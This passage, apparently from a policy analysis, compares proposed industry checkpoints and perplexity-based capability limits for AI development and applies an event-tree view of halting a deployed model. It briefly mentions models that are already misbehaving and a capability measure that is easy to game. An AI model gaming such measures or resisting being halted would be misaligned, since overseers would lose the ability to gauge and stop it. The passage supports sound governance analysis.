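Some AI companies have proposed stopping points for development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated "checkpoints" and for independent evaluators inside AI companies. As Perez describes the checkpoints, companies would agree not to pass a defined level of capability before meeting stated conditions. The evaluators would have the same access as employees and a right to publish. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, but it would be voluntary.

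According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

Both proposals offer a trigger, but neither gives an outside body the legal power to enforce it or sets a deadline for suspending a model that is already misbehaving. In the event tree, they would mainly change how often dangerous faults arise and how well developers have prepared for them. They would not directly lower the HEP for halting a deployed model.

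A numerical limit has an advantage over general promises of caution, because reactor crews seem to act more consistently when a set reading is their signal to start. But the measurement has to track the danger. At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level was a clear number, but it misled the operators. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.
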